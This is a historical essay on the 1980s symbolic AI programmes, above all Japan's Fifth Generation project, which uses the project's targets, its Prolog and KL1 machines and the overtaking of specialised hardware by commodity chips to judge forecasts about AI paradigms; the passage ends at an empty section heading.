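# What the national symbolic AI programmes of the 1980s teach about forecasting AI paradigms

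## Symbolic AI, deep learning and what a paradigm forecast claims

In the 1980s the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain, together with the European Community, funded large research programmes in artificial intelligence (AI). The best known was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. The programmes focused mainly on machines that would reason with explicit rules and logic, whereas today's leading AI systems use deep learning. Some people now argue that general, human-level AI is near, and that it will come from a method people could inspect more easily than deep learning. The 1980s programmes are an obvious source of evidence about such claims.

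### Knowledge as written rules

*Symbolic AI* is AI that stores knowledge as explicit symbols, rules or logical statements, which a program then manipulates. The approach is as old as the field. The Logic Theorist, a program from 1955–56 that some historians regard as the first AI program, searched for proofs in formal logic and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one part of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Moews and Shrager (2026) got two early versions of the program running again in *Executable Archaeology*.

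*Logic programming* takes the idea further. The programmer writes logical statements, and the computer runs them by drawing inferences. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog. A group in Marseille completed its first version in 1972. Here is a complete Prolog program with two facts and one rule.

```
has_parent(tom, ruth).
has_sister(ruth, jane).
has_aunt(X, A) :- has_parent(X, P), has_sister(P, A).
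```

The facts mean that Tom has a parent called Ruth and that Ruth has a sister called Jane. Capital letters mark variables, and the sign `:-` means "if". So the rule means that X has an aunt A if X has a parent P and P has a sister A. To find Tom's aunt, a user types the query `has_aunt(tom, Who)`, and the computer works as follows.

1. It goes down the program looking for a line whose left-hand side matches the query. Only the rule fits. The computer sets X to `tom` and ties A to `Who`.
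2. It replaces the query with the rule's two conditions, `has_parent(tom, P)` and `has_sister(P, Who)`.
3. The first condition matches the first fact, provided that P is `ruth`.
4. The second condition has now become `has_sister(ruth, Who)`. It matches the second fact if `Who` is `jane`. Nothing remains to prove, so the computer prints `Who = jane`.

Suppose the program also listed Tom's father, one line above Ruth, and the father had no sister. The computer would try him first, fail at the second condition, undo that choice and go on to Ruth, a process called backtracking. The same three lines work in reverse, so the query `has_aunt(Who, jane)` returns Tom.

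A reader can check such a program without running it, because each line is a statement that is either true or false of the family. Apt, in *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, says this makes such programs easier to understand and develop. He also warns that programs written straight from the logic often run inefficiently, so the programmer still has to know how the machine searches.

The program also contains only what someone typed in. If the family counts an uncle's wife as an aunt, somebody has to notice the gap and write a second rule. The store of facts and rules is the system's *knowledge base*, and researchers call the work of filling it *knowledge acquisition*. That work is trivial for three lines about Tom, but it is most of the job of building a system that covers medicine or everyday life.

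### Knowledge as learned weights

A neural network can learn the same relation without a rule. It consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the output of each unit below it by the weight of their connection, adds up the results, and turns the sum into an output between 0 and 1. *Deep learning* means training networks with many such layers on data. The weights store what the network learns.

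Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a small network on this sort of material. They drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees yield 104 statements of the form "Colin has-aunt so-and-so", covering twelve relations such as father and niece. The network had an input unit for each person and each relation, an output unit for each person who might be the answer, and three layers of units in between.

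The weights started as small random numbers. The researchers ran 100 of the 104 statements through the network and measured how far its outputs *y* lay from the correct outputs *d*:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The sum runs over all output units and all examples. Back-propagation, the procedure in the paper's title, works from the output layer downwards and calculates how much the error E would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. In its simplest form it then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

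Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the step. After 1,500 sweeps through the examples the network had all 100 right.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) reports testing the network on four statements left out of its training. The network was trained twice from different random starts, and got all four right in one run and three in the other. This was a very small test, and the method generalised poorly when many more statements were left out. Still, the network had found structure that nobody gave it. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked which generation a person belonged to, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

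No line in this network defines an aunt. The knowledge is spread over several hundred weights, which are also used for the other eleven relations. Unlike the Prolog program, the network does not run in reverse. Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term, but it would have been larger and slower to train. The researchers did not have to write rules, because the training procedure set the weights from the examples they supplied.

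The two approaches can also be combined in a *hybrid system*, which joins neural networks with symbolic parts. *ANDRE* (2026) describes one that learns from examples of grandparents and produces four readable Prolog-style rules, one each for a mother's mother, a father's father, a mother's father and a father's mother. Family relations remain a standard exercise for such work, and *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) includes five of them in its main benchmark.

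### What expert systems could do by 1980

Around 1980, the strongest practical argument for symbolic AI was the *expert system*, a program that performs a narrow task by applying rules taken from human specialists.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford, recommended drugs for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases on paper, a sample they admitted was small, to the program and to eight people, from a medical student to Stanford's own specialists. Eight outside experts rated the resulting prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists, and none of the human prescribers scored higher than the program.

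R1, later known as XCON, did commercial work. It took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. Its builder, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, recounts in *The Formative Years* that the manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had already tried and failed several times to automate the job. R1 became usable after less than one person-year of work. In a trial on 50 real orders, it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. McDermott reports in *R1* (1980) that by June 1980 the program had 772 rules and had configured more than 500 orders since January.

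The way R1 improved may have mattered more to research funders than its score. When an expert spotted an error, McDermott looked for the rule responsible and corrected it or split it in two. The program got better as the rules accumulated, with no sign of a limit. Funders could reasonably conclude that much broader systems would need many more rules and much faster machines to run them, both of which a government could pay for.

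McDermott's own account gives some reasons for caution. He called the task very narrow. He also thought the project had been lucky in its starting point. Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components, and he believed that if the team had started there, the company would probably never have adopted R1. Handling the special cases also took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. These remarks seem more important now than they probably did in 1981, when they were asides in a success story.

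### General AI, paradigms and transparency

*General AI* means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Neither of these programs came near it, because each worked only in its own field, MYCIN on treating infections and R1 on configuring computers. But people have read general promise into narrow results since AI research began. In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class that he and Allen Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. At that point they had only a design for the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic.

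A *paradigm* is a shared choice of method, tools and measures of success on which a research community builds. Logic programming is a clear example. Its method is inference and its main tool is Prolog. With these, as Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, the field could rate performance in inferences per second instead of calculations per second. (The query about Tom's aunt takes three inferences, one for the rule and one for each fact.) People who train neural networks use a different measure, the error on examples the network has not seen. A paradigm can make fast progress by its own measure while getting no closer to general AI, so progress reports from inside it are hard for outsiders to use as evidence.

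*Transparency* is how far a person can find out why a system did something and predict what it will do next. Builders of expert systems cared about it early. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Bruce Buchanan, who worked on MYCIN, listed it as a goal for such programs, along with usefulness and performance. The aunt program does well on both parts of the definition. Larger symbolic systems are less clearly transparent. Anyone can read one of R1's rules in English, but a typical order set off about a thousand rule applications in a row, so someone who had read the rules could not necessarily predict the outcome.

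Neural networks start out less transparent than symbolic systems. Hinton remarked in 1986 that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" whose predictions took heavy computation to work out. He could still tell what some units in the family network were doing. According to the abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, researchers could see what a similar model from 1985 had learned because it was tiny. The abstract also describes today's large language models, which are far larger, as descendants of that model. Transparency is therefore a matter of degree in both traditions, and it declines as systems grow.

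### The four parts of a forecast

A *paradigm forecast* is a claim that a named method will reach a named capability by a named date with named resources. Each of the four parts can be right or wrong separately.

The capability is what the system is supposed to do, and it needs a test that an outsider could apply. "Translates business letters that clerks then send without changes" is easier to score than "understands language". The method is the paradigm expected to produce that capability. The forecast needs a date because without one it can never fail, and because predicting a capability that arrives five years late is a much smaller error than predicting one that never arrives. Resources cover money, people and machines. If half the promised budget never turns up, a missed target is weaker evidence against the method than it seems.

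A paradigm forecast can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Suppose that in 1980 a postal ministry forecasts that within fifteen years, and for $50 million, a program of hand-coded rules about strokes and loops will read the address on 95% of handwritten envelopes. Fifteen years later, sorting machines do read 95% of them, but they use neural networks that engineers elsewhere trained on scanned envelopes. The ministry has spent its $50 million, and its own rule-based reader is stuck at 60%. The ministry was right about the capability and the date, but wrong about the method and about what its budget would achieve with that method.

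Whether this counts as a good forecast depends on who relied on it. A union that wanted to know if sorting jobs were at risk got sound advice, but a college that trained five hundred people to write rules about pen strokes did not. Neither did an official who had promised that an inspector could look up the rule responsible when a letter went astray, because that promise depended entirely on the method. Anyone who says today that general AI will arrive by a more transparent route is in the official's position, because the claim about transparency could still be wrong even if general AI is near.

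Each uncertain part of a forecast also lowers the probability of the whole. Someone who gives the first of four parts a 70% chance, and each later part 70% assuming the earlier ones hold, has given the whole forecast a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A confident forecaster may never do that multiplication, because each part sounds likely enough on its own.

What did the programmes of the 1980s predict about capability, method, date and resources, and how did each prediction turn out? How much should that record count when someone claims today that a more transparent approach than deep learning will soon lead to general AI?

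## What Japan forecast, 1979 to 1982

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked a committee what kind of computer Japan would need in the 1990s. The committee met at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Its members included people from the big Japanese computer makers, a bank and a shipbuilder. Profits from bicycle races helped fund its report.

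The outcome was JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). Japan announced the project at an international conference in Tokyo that October. The committee defined the fifth generation by what people could do with it, whereas engineers had distinguished earlier generations mainly by their components, such as vacuum tubes and transistors.

### From social needs to logic programming

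The committee started from national problems. Productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services had barely risen. Japan supplied only about 15% of its own energy, and 12% of its people would be 65 or older by 1990. The committee expected better computers to help with all of these problems. It saw signs, for example, that farming and fishing could become efficient enough to feed the whole country.

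Existing computers seemed unfit for such work. Their designers had built them for arithmetic, at a time when hardware was expensive. Software now cost more than hardware, a problem known as the software crisis. Companies also kept to old designs so that they could go on running the large amount of old software they owned.

The committee hoped that AI would get round these problems, but it was fairly candid about the field's limits. It noted that research on machine translation had declined because the task had proved too difficult, and that programs for understanding language could still handle only small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It gave three reasons for the limits of these programs: researchers were often content to solve a problem in principle, computers were too slow at inference for large experiments, and preparing and entering the data took a lot of work. It judged that slow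 computers did the most harm.

Much of the project rested on that judgement, but JIPDEC printed no measurements to support it. Building a much faster inference machine made sense if slow inference was holding AI back, but if the main obstacle was knowledge acquisition, the machine would mostly run the same small programs sooner. The plan included tools for building knowledge bases and some machine learning, but half of its 26 research themes were about computer architecture and chip design, and only two were specifically about knowledge bases.

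Kazuhiro Fuchi chaired the subcommittee on theory. He ran the information sciences division of a government laboratory and later directed the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which carried out the project. Fuchi conjectured that logic programming would connect knowledge processing with parallel hardware, which researchers had so far studied separately.

The argument for the knowledge side appears in Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*. Experts' knowledge can take the form of rules, and inference is the way to combine rules. A machine that draws inferences quickly is therefore a machine for processing knowledge. Language seemed to fit too. Take the grammatical rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. In Prolog, slightly simplified from Fuchi's version, it becomes a single line:

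```
sentence(S0, S2) :- noun_phrase(S0, S1), verb_phrase(S1, S2).
```

Here S0 is the text at the start, S1 is what remains after the noun phrase, and S2 is what remains after the verb phrase. Given a dictionary and more rules of this kind, Prolog's ordinary search can work out the structure of a sentence without a separate program. Prolog suits this task because it came out of research on machine translation.

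Logic programming was attractive for hardware because a logic program leaves much of the order of work open. A conventional program is a sequence of steps, which is hard to divide among processors. In the search for Tom's aunt, ordinary Prolog tries his father first and moves on to Ruth only when that search fails. With two processors, each could search through one parent, and the second would find Jane without waiting for the first to fail.

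Parallel execution has limits. The computer cannot usefully look for a parent's sister until it has identified the parent, so those two steps have to run one after the other. A query with only two alternatives leaves the third processor idle. In 1981 nobody knew how much parallel work large, realistic knowledge programs would contain.

JIPDEC left some room for error on the hardware. It listed six candidate designs and planned to cut them to three in the middle of the project and to one or two by the end. One was the dataflow machine, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive. The committee wanted dataflow hardware to run logic programs, but admitted that the theory for combining the two was incomplete. It hedged less on the language, planning a single one for all the machines, with work on it to start from Prolog.

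Fuchi's conjecture therefore contained two claims, and one could be true while the other was false. Logic programs might run very well on parallel machines but still be a poor way to represent what a doctor or a translator knows.

### The targets

The committee's most ambitious forecast was that "intelligence will be greatly improved to approach that of a human being." JIPDEC (1982) repeated it in a summary for foreign readers. People would talk to the machine, show it pictures or type everyday language, and it would work out what they meant even from a vague request. It would make common-sense judgements without instructions. Ideally, it would also write its own programs from a plain description of what the user wanted.

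The committee hedged some of its forecasts. It called the automatic writing of programs an ideal, and thought it "quite natural to hope" for a "quantum leap" in computer technology in about ten years. It also separated its ten-year target from its final aim, information processing comparable to the human brain's, for which it gave no date. It is therefore debatable whether the committee was forecasting general AI at all.

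Chapter 4 of the 1981 report is much more specific. For most tasks, the committee set one target for the middle of the project and another for the end.

| Task | Halfway target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translators |
| Answering questions in specialist fields | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
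| Typing from speech | Hundreds to thousands of words, in simple sentences | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Recognising speakers by voice | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Finding stored pictures | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures, in a tenth of a second on average |
| Knowledge base machine | 2,000 rules, 1 million data items | 20,000 rules, 100 million data items (100 gigabytes) |
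| Playing the board game Go | Amateur "subgrade 10" | Amateur grade 1 |

These were large numbers for the time. The knowledge base machine was to hold about 26 times as many rules as R1 had in June 1980.

Most of the figures, though, describe a system's size rather than how well it would work. A program with 10,000 rules can still give bad answers. Even the 90% for translation is ambiguous, because JIPDEC did not define accuracy. If it meant that nine words in ten would be right, and errors fall independently, only about 12% of twenty-word sentences (0.9 to the power of 20) would contain no errors, and an editor would have to repair the rest. If it meant nine sentences in ten, the editor would have to repair only one in ten. The cost limit is a better test, because a customer could check it against a translator's bill. Go is a better test still, because a program could earn a rank the way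 players do, by beating other players.

The target speed was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). JIPDEC estimated that existing machines ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so the target was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. A computer running at 100,000 LIPS could answer the three-inference query about Tom's aunt roughly 33,000 times a second, and one running at 1 billion LIPS could answer it 333 million times a second.

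Much of that increase had to come from parallel processing. The committee also planned a personal machine for researchers, with a target speed of at most 1 million LIPS. A thousand processors of that speed would reach 1 billion LIPS only if none had to wait for another.

### The schedule

The plan had three stages, which Fuchi says would last three, four and three years. In the first, researchers would work on theory, specify the core language and build personal machines for their own use. In the second, they would build small prototypes that met the halfway targets. In the third, they would combine the software with the chosen hardware in full prototypes.

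JIPDEC had aimed to complete those prototypes in 1990. According to Gaines's overview, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, the project started in April 1982, so its ten years ran to 1992.

### Why a ministry would pay

The committee argued that Japan, now an economic power, should stop playing "catch-up" and set its own research goals. Leading in computers would give the country bargaining power abroad and meet an obligation to contribute new technology to the world. The committee also argued that Japan needed machines to raise output per worker outside the factories, because its ageing population meant higher medical and welfare costs and relatively fewer workers.

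The software crisis helps explain why this was a job for the state. A company whose customers relied on its existing programs had little reason to design a computer that could not run them well, and even less when the product was ten years away and competitors could learn from the results. The committee wanted a central body independent of any one company, with manufacturers, universities and laboratories doing much of the research under its direction. By Gaines's count, ICOT began with 40 researchers on loan from industry.

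Gaines suspected that the programme was also meant to create a market for chips. In his view, chip makers were heading for a surplus that only consumers could absorb, and most consumers would not buy computers that took technical skill to use. Speech input and everyday language would make computers easier to sell to them. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and JIPDEC's own case was mainly about social needs and technological leadership. But the two explanations are fairly compatible, since the committee also expected chips to become far more powerful and wanted ordinary people to use computers without training.

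Few of these reasons required anyone to believe that human-like machines were close. MITI could have thought the top targets unlikely and still wanted Japanese engineers to gain ten years' experience of original research. The committee described the project as an experiment in how to organise such research, and wrote that finding a dead end early was no less important than succeeding. The decision to fund the project is therefore rather weak evidence of how confident MITI or the committee was in the technical forecast.

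### How the claims grew abroad

Gaines recalls that the announcement shocked Western researchers, partly because it gave AI a status it did not yet have in their own countries. Journalists then made the project sound bigger than it was. MITI was also funding a separate supercomputer for numerical work, and many press reports treated the two as one project.

Some of the wording also became stronger. JIPDEC had written that the machines' intelligence would "approach" that of a human being, but Gaines quotes a 1982 text by Moto-oka that says "match" instead. The wording may have changed between versions, or Gaines may have copied it wrongly, but either way readers abroad got the stronger claim.

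The book that did most to spread the story was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading builder of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Its subtitle called the project "Japan's Computer Challenge to the World". Their magazine article of the same title (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war, and adds that officers of the Imperial Japanese Navy memorised his treatise. JIPDEC had also discussed competition, but alongside food, old age and international cooperation.

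In his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote that the book predicted substantial success for the Japanese and warned that the United States would fall behind without a comparable effort. This was a larger claim than that of the JIPDEC committee, which had set out what it hoped to build and allowed for failure along the way. Feigenbaum and McCorduck presented Japanese success as likely and as a reason for Americans to act.

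McCarthy complained that "knowledge information processing", the project's name for its goal, was vague and committed nobody to any particular performance. The tables in JIPDEC's chapter 4 partly address this complaint, but he had a point, since so many of their entries are counts of words and rules. In an earlier draft of the *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he also separated the parallel logic machines, which he considered fairly straightforward engineering and likely to succeed, from the grander goal. That distinction is more useful than a single verdict on the whole project because it assigns different odds to the hardware and to the intelligence people hoped to get from it.

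Fuchi could sound more modest than his foreign readers. When Creative Computing (1984) interviewed him, he stressed the long term and talked about personal computers in schools. He thought everyday language would let pupils use them to explore other subjects, which would help them more than programming lessons. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, argues that "AI" meant something different in Japan, where the project tied it more closely to social and economic life. American visitors looked for the aims of American AI research, did not find them, and missed how far the Japanese aims differed. This explains some of the confusion, but it does not account for the sentence about approaching human intelligence, which JIPDEC itself published in English.

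### Early assessments from outside

*A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) was one of the first assessments by a specialist. It gave David Warren's personal view of the project, its significance and the reactions to it, and described the planned computers as "highly innovative". Few people were better placed to judge the choice of Prolog, because Warren had helped to make the language fast enough for practical use at Edinburgh in the 1970s. But he was not neutral, since a national project based on Prolog raised the standing of his own field.

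To check the track record of such forecasts, Gaines went back to a 1974 analysis by Withington, who had also predicted a fifth generation of computers, starting in 1982. Withington expected it to use magnetic bubble and laser holographic memories. Bubble memory then lost out to semiconductors, and the interactive languages he expected in the fifth generation were already a major part of the fourth. Gaines also recalled that people had oversold AI in the 1960s and that a backlash had followed in the 1970s, and he asked whether the same thing was happening again. The project had doubters from the start. When it ended, Fuchi recalled facing criticism ten years earlier for being "too reckless", according to a *New York Times* passage reprinted by San José State University.

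In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, the linguist J. Marshall Unger (1987) attacked the reasons for wanting the machines. Written Japanese uses thousands of kanji, characters that are awkward to type, and Unger argued that more computing power would not remove the handicap that kanji impose. He also thought it a false hope that untrained people would be able to use the new machines. JIPDEC's plans give this criticism some force, because they included office systems that would handle Japanese naturally, spoken entry of characters, and automatic conversion between kanji and the simpler phonetic script.

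Unger's criticism doesn't depend on the technical one. ICOT could have met every speed target and still failed to make Japanese offices much more productive. But by 1987 the project was five years old and Unger had seen half of it, while Warren wrote within a year of the announcement.

### What an outsider could check

Capability is the most uneven of the four parts of Japan's paradigm forecast. The targets for Go and for the cost of translation could be tested fairly, but "approach that of a human being" could not, because the committee never described a test that would settle it. Some of the testable targets also changed. Translation had been the first application on JIPDEC's list, but by 1987 Fuchi was telling a conference on machine translation that the project did not directly include it, although the project might supply techniques for it. Anyone scoring the project has to choose between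 the 1981 targets and the later ones.

The method was logic programming on purpose-built parallel machines. Fuchi wrote in 1987 that researchers at ICOT expected the inference machine to replace the general-purpose computer. An outsider could check that by comparing the new machines with commodity hardware (mass-market general-purpose chips). The comparison must use hardware from the same year because JIPDEC set its speed target against the computers of 1981. A machine could reach 100 million LIPS and still be a poor buy if ordinary computers had improved nearly as much since then.

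The dates were clear, and the halfway targets meant that nobody had to wait ten years for the first results. JIPDEC weakened the targets somewhat by allowing the project to amend the final ones in the intermediate stage. That is reasonable in research, where people learn as they go, but it also makes a missed target easier to overlook.

The committee explained how to choose leaders and how universities, companies and government should share the work, but it gave no figure for the budget or the number of staff. If the project fell short, its supporters could say that it had needed more money, and nobody could check that claim against the original plan.

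## What the Fifth Generation project built, 1982 to 1995

The 1981 plan gave no budget, but the project had cost 54.15 billion yen by the time it closed. Akira Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $416.54 million, or about $38 million a year. ICOT's research staff grew from 40 to about 100.

Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre, broke down the spending in an overview included in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The three-year first stage cost about 8 billion yen, and the four-year second stage cost about 22 billion. MITI spent another 21 billion from 1989 to 1991, then 3.6 billion on an eleventh year, added so that researchers could evaluate and improve the finished system. MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance.

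### The machines

ICOT first needed computers for its own programmers, so it developed the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), which had a single processor designed to run a form of Prolog called KL0. In his lecture slides *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), Kazunori Ueda (2018), who later designed the core of the project's main language, dates the first PSI to 25 December 1983 and puts its speed at 35,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). He dates the PSI-II to December 1986 and gives it 330,000 to 400,000 LIPS, about ten times the speed of the first.

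Some of that gain came from better software design. The PSI-II used David Warren's scheme for compiling Prolog into simple instructions. As Körner and colleagues explain, the same scheme became the standard design for Prolog on ordinary computers, so it did not depend on ICOT's special hardware.

In March 1988 ICOT had its first large parallel machine, the Multi-PSI, which joined 64 PSI-II processors in a grid. It reached 5 million LIPS, only about fifteen times the speed of one PSI-II, although the comparison is rough because the two machines ran different languages.

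The final stage produced five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), with different internal designs. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors in groups of eight, and each group shared a memory. ICOT's demonstration guide, *Parallel Inference System*, gives its speed as about 250 million rule applications a second. Ueda gives 200 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) for another model, PIM/m, which had 256 processors. ICOT measured PIM/p on a tiny program that joins two lists, so its figure is closer to a peak speed than to the speed of a large program. *Parallel Basic Software*, by ICOT's Takashi Chikayama (1994), reports that messages between distant processors took a long time. Programmers therefore had to keep related data close together, which they could do for many problems without losing much parallelism.

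All the parallel machines ran the same operating system, PIMOS, which managed the processors and gave programmers tools for debugging and for seeing how work was spread across the processors. ICOT wrote it entirely in its parallel logic language, KL1. The first version had 44,000 lines and took half a year to write.

PIMOS also tested whether logic programming could be used to write an operating system. An operating system has to keep track of things that change, such as which processors are busy, and many computer scientists thought logic unsuitable for that. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, considered PIMOS proof that they were wrong, but he conceded that KL1 was not a purely logical language, which weakens the proof somewhat.

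### What KL1 gave up

KL1 looks like Prolog but runs very differently. Furukawa's group began designing it in April 1983. They wanted to write parallel algorithms and operating systems in it, and Prolog could not describe processes that run at the same time and exchange messages. That October they invited the inventors of two experimental languages that could. One of them, Ehud Shapiro of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, told the group that its list of requirements had "too many good features".

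The group then looked for the smallest set of features that would make logic programming work for concurrent processes. In December 1984, Ueda proposed a language called Guarded Horn Clauses as an answer, and had a prototype running after a day and a half of work. KL1 extends Guarded Horn Clauses with the features an operating system needs, such as a way to assign processes to processors.

KL1 differs from Prolog in how it would handle two offices sending letters to one printer, where a program has to merge two streams into one. In the style of KL1, this takes four rules.

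```
merge([A|Xs], Ys, Zs) :- true | Zs = [A|Rest], merge(Xs, Ys, Rest).
merge(Xs, [A|Ys], Zs) :- true | Zs = [A|Rest], merge(Xs, Ys, Rest).
merge([], Ys, Zs) :- true | Zs = Ys.
merge(Xs, [], Zs) :- true | Zs = Xs.
```

The notation `[A|Xs]` means a stream whose first letter is A and whose later letters are Xs, and `[]` is a stream that has ended. Xs and Ys are the incoming streams, and Zs is the stream to the printer. The part of a rule before the upright bar in the middle is the *guard*, a condition that must hold before the computer may use the rule. Here the guard only checks what has arrived, and `true` means there is no further condition. The first rule means that if a letter has arrived from the first office, the program passes it to the printer and goes on merging. The second rule does the same for the second office, and the last two deal with a stream that has ended.

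Suppose the first office sends letters a and b, the second sends x, and x arrives first.

1. Nothing has come from the first office, so the computer cannot yet tell whether the first rule applies. The guard of the second rule succeeds.
2. The computer commits to the second rule and drops the others for this step. It passes x to the printer, which can start work immediately.
3. When a and b arrive, the computer passes them on with the first rule. The printer receives x, a, b.

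If a and x are both waiting, two guards can succeed. The computer picks one rule and never goes back to try the other, which is called *committed choice*.

Prolog would treat the same rules, without the guards, as a description of every possible merge. Given the complete lists [a, b] and [x], it would first return [a, b, x]. If asked for more answers, it would backtrack and find [a, x, b] and then [x, a, b]. Given only a printed sequence, Prolog could also work backwards to the pairs of streams that might have produced it, whereas a KL1 program would wait forever for letters to arrive.

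Committed choice makes parallel work much easier to manage. A KL1 variable's value never changes once it is set, so every processor can safely use it as soon as it appears. If the computer could backtrack, the value might be withdrawn, and any processor that had already used it might have to undo its work, which is impossible for something like a printed page. Processes also stay in step without extra instructions, because a rule waits until its data arrives.

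A direct translation of the program about Tom's aunt into KL1 might commit to Tom's father, find that he has no sister, and fail, even though Ruth has one. The programmer would have to write by hand the search that Prolog does automatically, for example by listing both parents and checking each. That is easy with two parents, but it is a lot of work in a knowledge base with thousands of rules, where one choice leads to many others. Chikayama acknowledged that giving up automatic search had made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog.

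Committed choice also means that a reader can tell from the rules that x, a, b is a valid merge, but not whether it will be the actual one. Carl Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, argues that logic alone cannot settle such steps, because the order in which messages arrive does not follow from any information the program had beforehand.

Groups elsewhere kept Prolog's search and still ran it in parallel, so ICOT may not have had to trade one for the other. Körner and colleagues describe two systems, Aurora and MUSE, that explored alternative branches at the same time. A third, &-Prolog, ran steps within a branch in parallel and sped programs up on machines whose processors shared one memory. These systems don't prove that ICOT chose wrongly, because it had a harder problem: it wanted hundreds of processors, most with separate memories, and an operating system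 in the same language. But Körner and colleagues think that leaving Prolog arguably reduced the project's impact.

The move from Prolog to KL1 also damaged Fuchi's conjecture that logic programming would connect knowledge processing with parallel hardware. KL1 suited the hardware well but was further from knowledge processing than Prolog, so ICOT had to build more layers of software on top of it to recover some of what the move had lost.

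### The demonstration programs

One of those layers was a theorem prover called MGTP. It starts from a set of axioms and works out what must follow, splitting into separate cases wherever an axiom allows alternatives. Different processors can work on different cases, so the method suits a parallel machine. Chikayama's best example is an automatic proof of an open problem about quasigroups, which are operations whose tables contain every symbol exactly once in each row and column. On some other classes of problem, MGTP did worse than provers that work backwards from the theorem, and application programmers did not like its notation.

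ICOT also demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, genetic data, computer-aided design and natural language. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Sten-Åke Tärnlund singled out the legal work as an interesting application and ranked ICOT's research with the best in the world.

None of these programs went into regular use. Feigenbaum, whose book had warned Americans about the project, wrote with Howard Shrobe in 1993 that ICOT had built an excellent system for parallel logic programming and reached its planned speed, but that its applications were only demonstrations. Japan's computer makers, who had lent ICOT many of its researchers, became disenchanted because they saw no stream of applications that their customers would find effective. Shapiro (1992) blamed both the lack of time and the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed the applications. He wrote that the people who needed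 the applications should have developed them.

### How ordinary processors caught up

Mark Stickel (1992) explained in *Report on ICOT* that a processor built for one language can beat a general-purpose chip on programs in that language, but its maker has to recover the development cost from far fewer customers. Sales of the mass-market chip pay for better versions, until it can compete even on work that does not suit it. Bibel added that general-purpose machines keep improving while engineers are still building a specialised one.

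These effects can quickly cancel a large advantage. Suppose a special chip is four times as fast as an ordinary chip designed at the same time, but takes three years longer to reach users. If ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months, they will be as fast as the special chip when it arrives, and they will cost less.

ICOT produced some of the best evidence on this. In a follow-on project that ran from April 1993 to March 1995 and cost another 2.8 billion yen, it rebuilt KL1 for ordinary Unix computers. The new version, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into the common language C, which standard compilers could then handle. Researchers also ran KLIC on a PIM/p processor without using the hardware's special features. On average it was about as fast as ICOT's original version, which had been designed around those features. Chikayama called the result unexpected.

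He suspected several causes. The original version used 64 bits for each pointer where KLIC used 32, so less data fitted into the processor's fast memory. Its hardware-supported method for recycling memory was not very effective. It also carried overhead from supporting parallel work, which the KLIC version did not, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. The test covered only single processors. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, found that when KLIC ran across several computers, its performance depended entirely on a general message-passing package, whereas the PIMs had dedicated networks. ICOT's special networks may therefore have been more valuable than its special processors.

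KL1 itself did well in these tests. KLIC ran standard test programs on ordinary computers about twice as fast as a widely used Prolog system, largely because it never had to backtrack. When Ueda revived KLIC in 2016, it ran ten times as fast on one core of a then-current machine as it had on ten cores twenty years earlier.

Fuchi's colleagues wrongly expected the inference machine to replace the general-purpose computer. Building special machines for research was easier to defend. Stickel thought that nothing on the market in 1992 suited ICOT's work better than these machines. Bibel was convinced that machines dedicated to logic programming would eventually become crucial, which has not happened.

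### Scoring the 1981 targets

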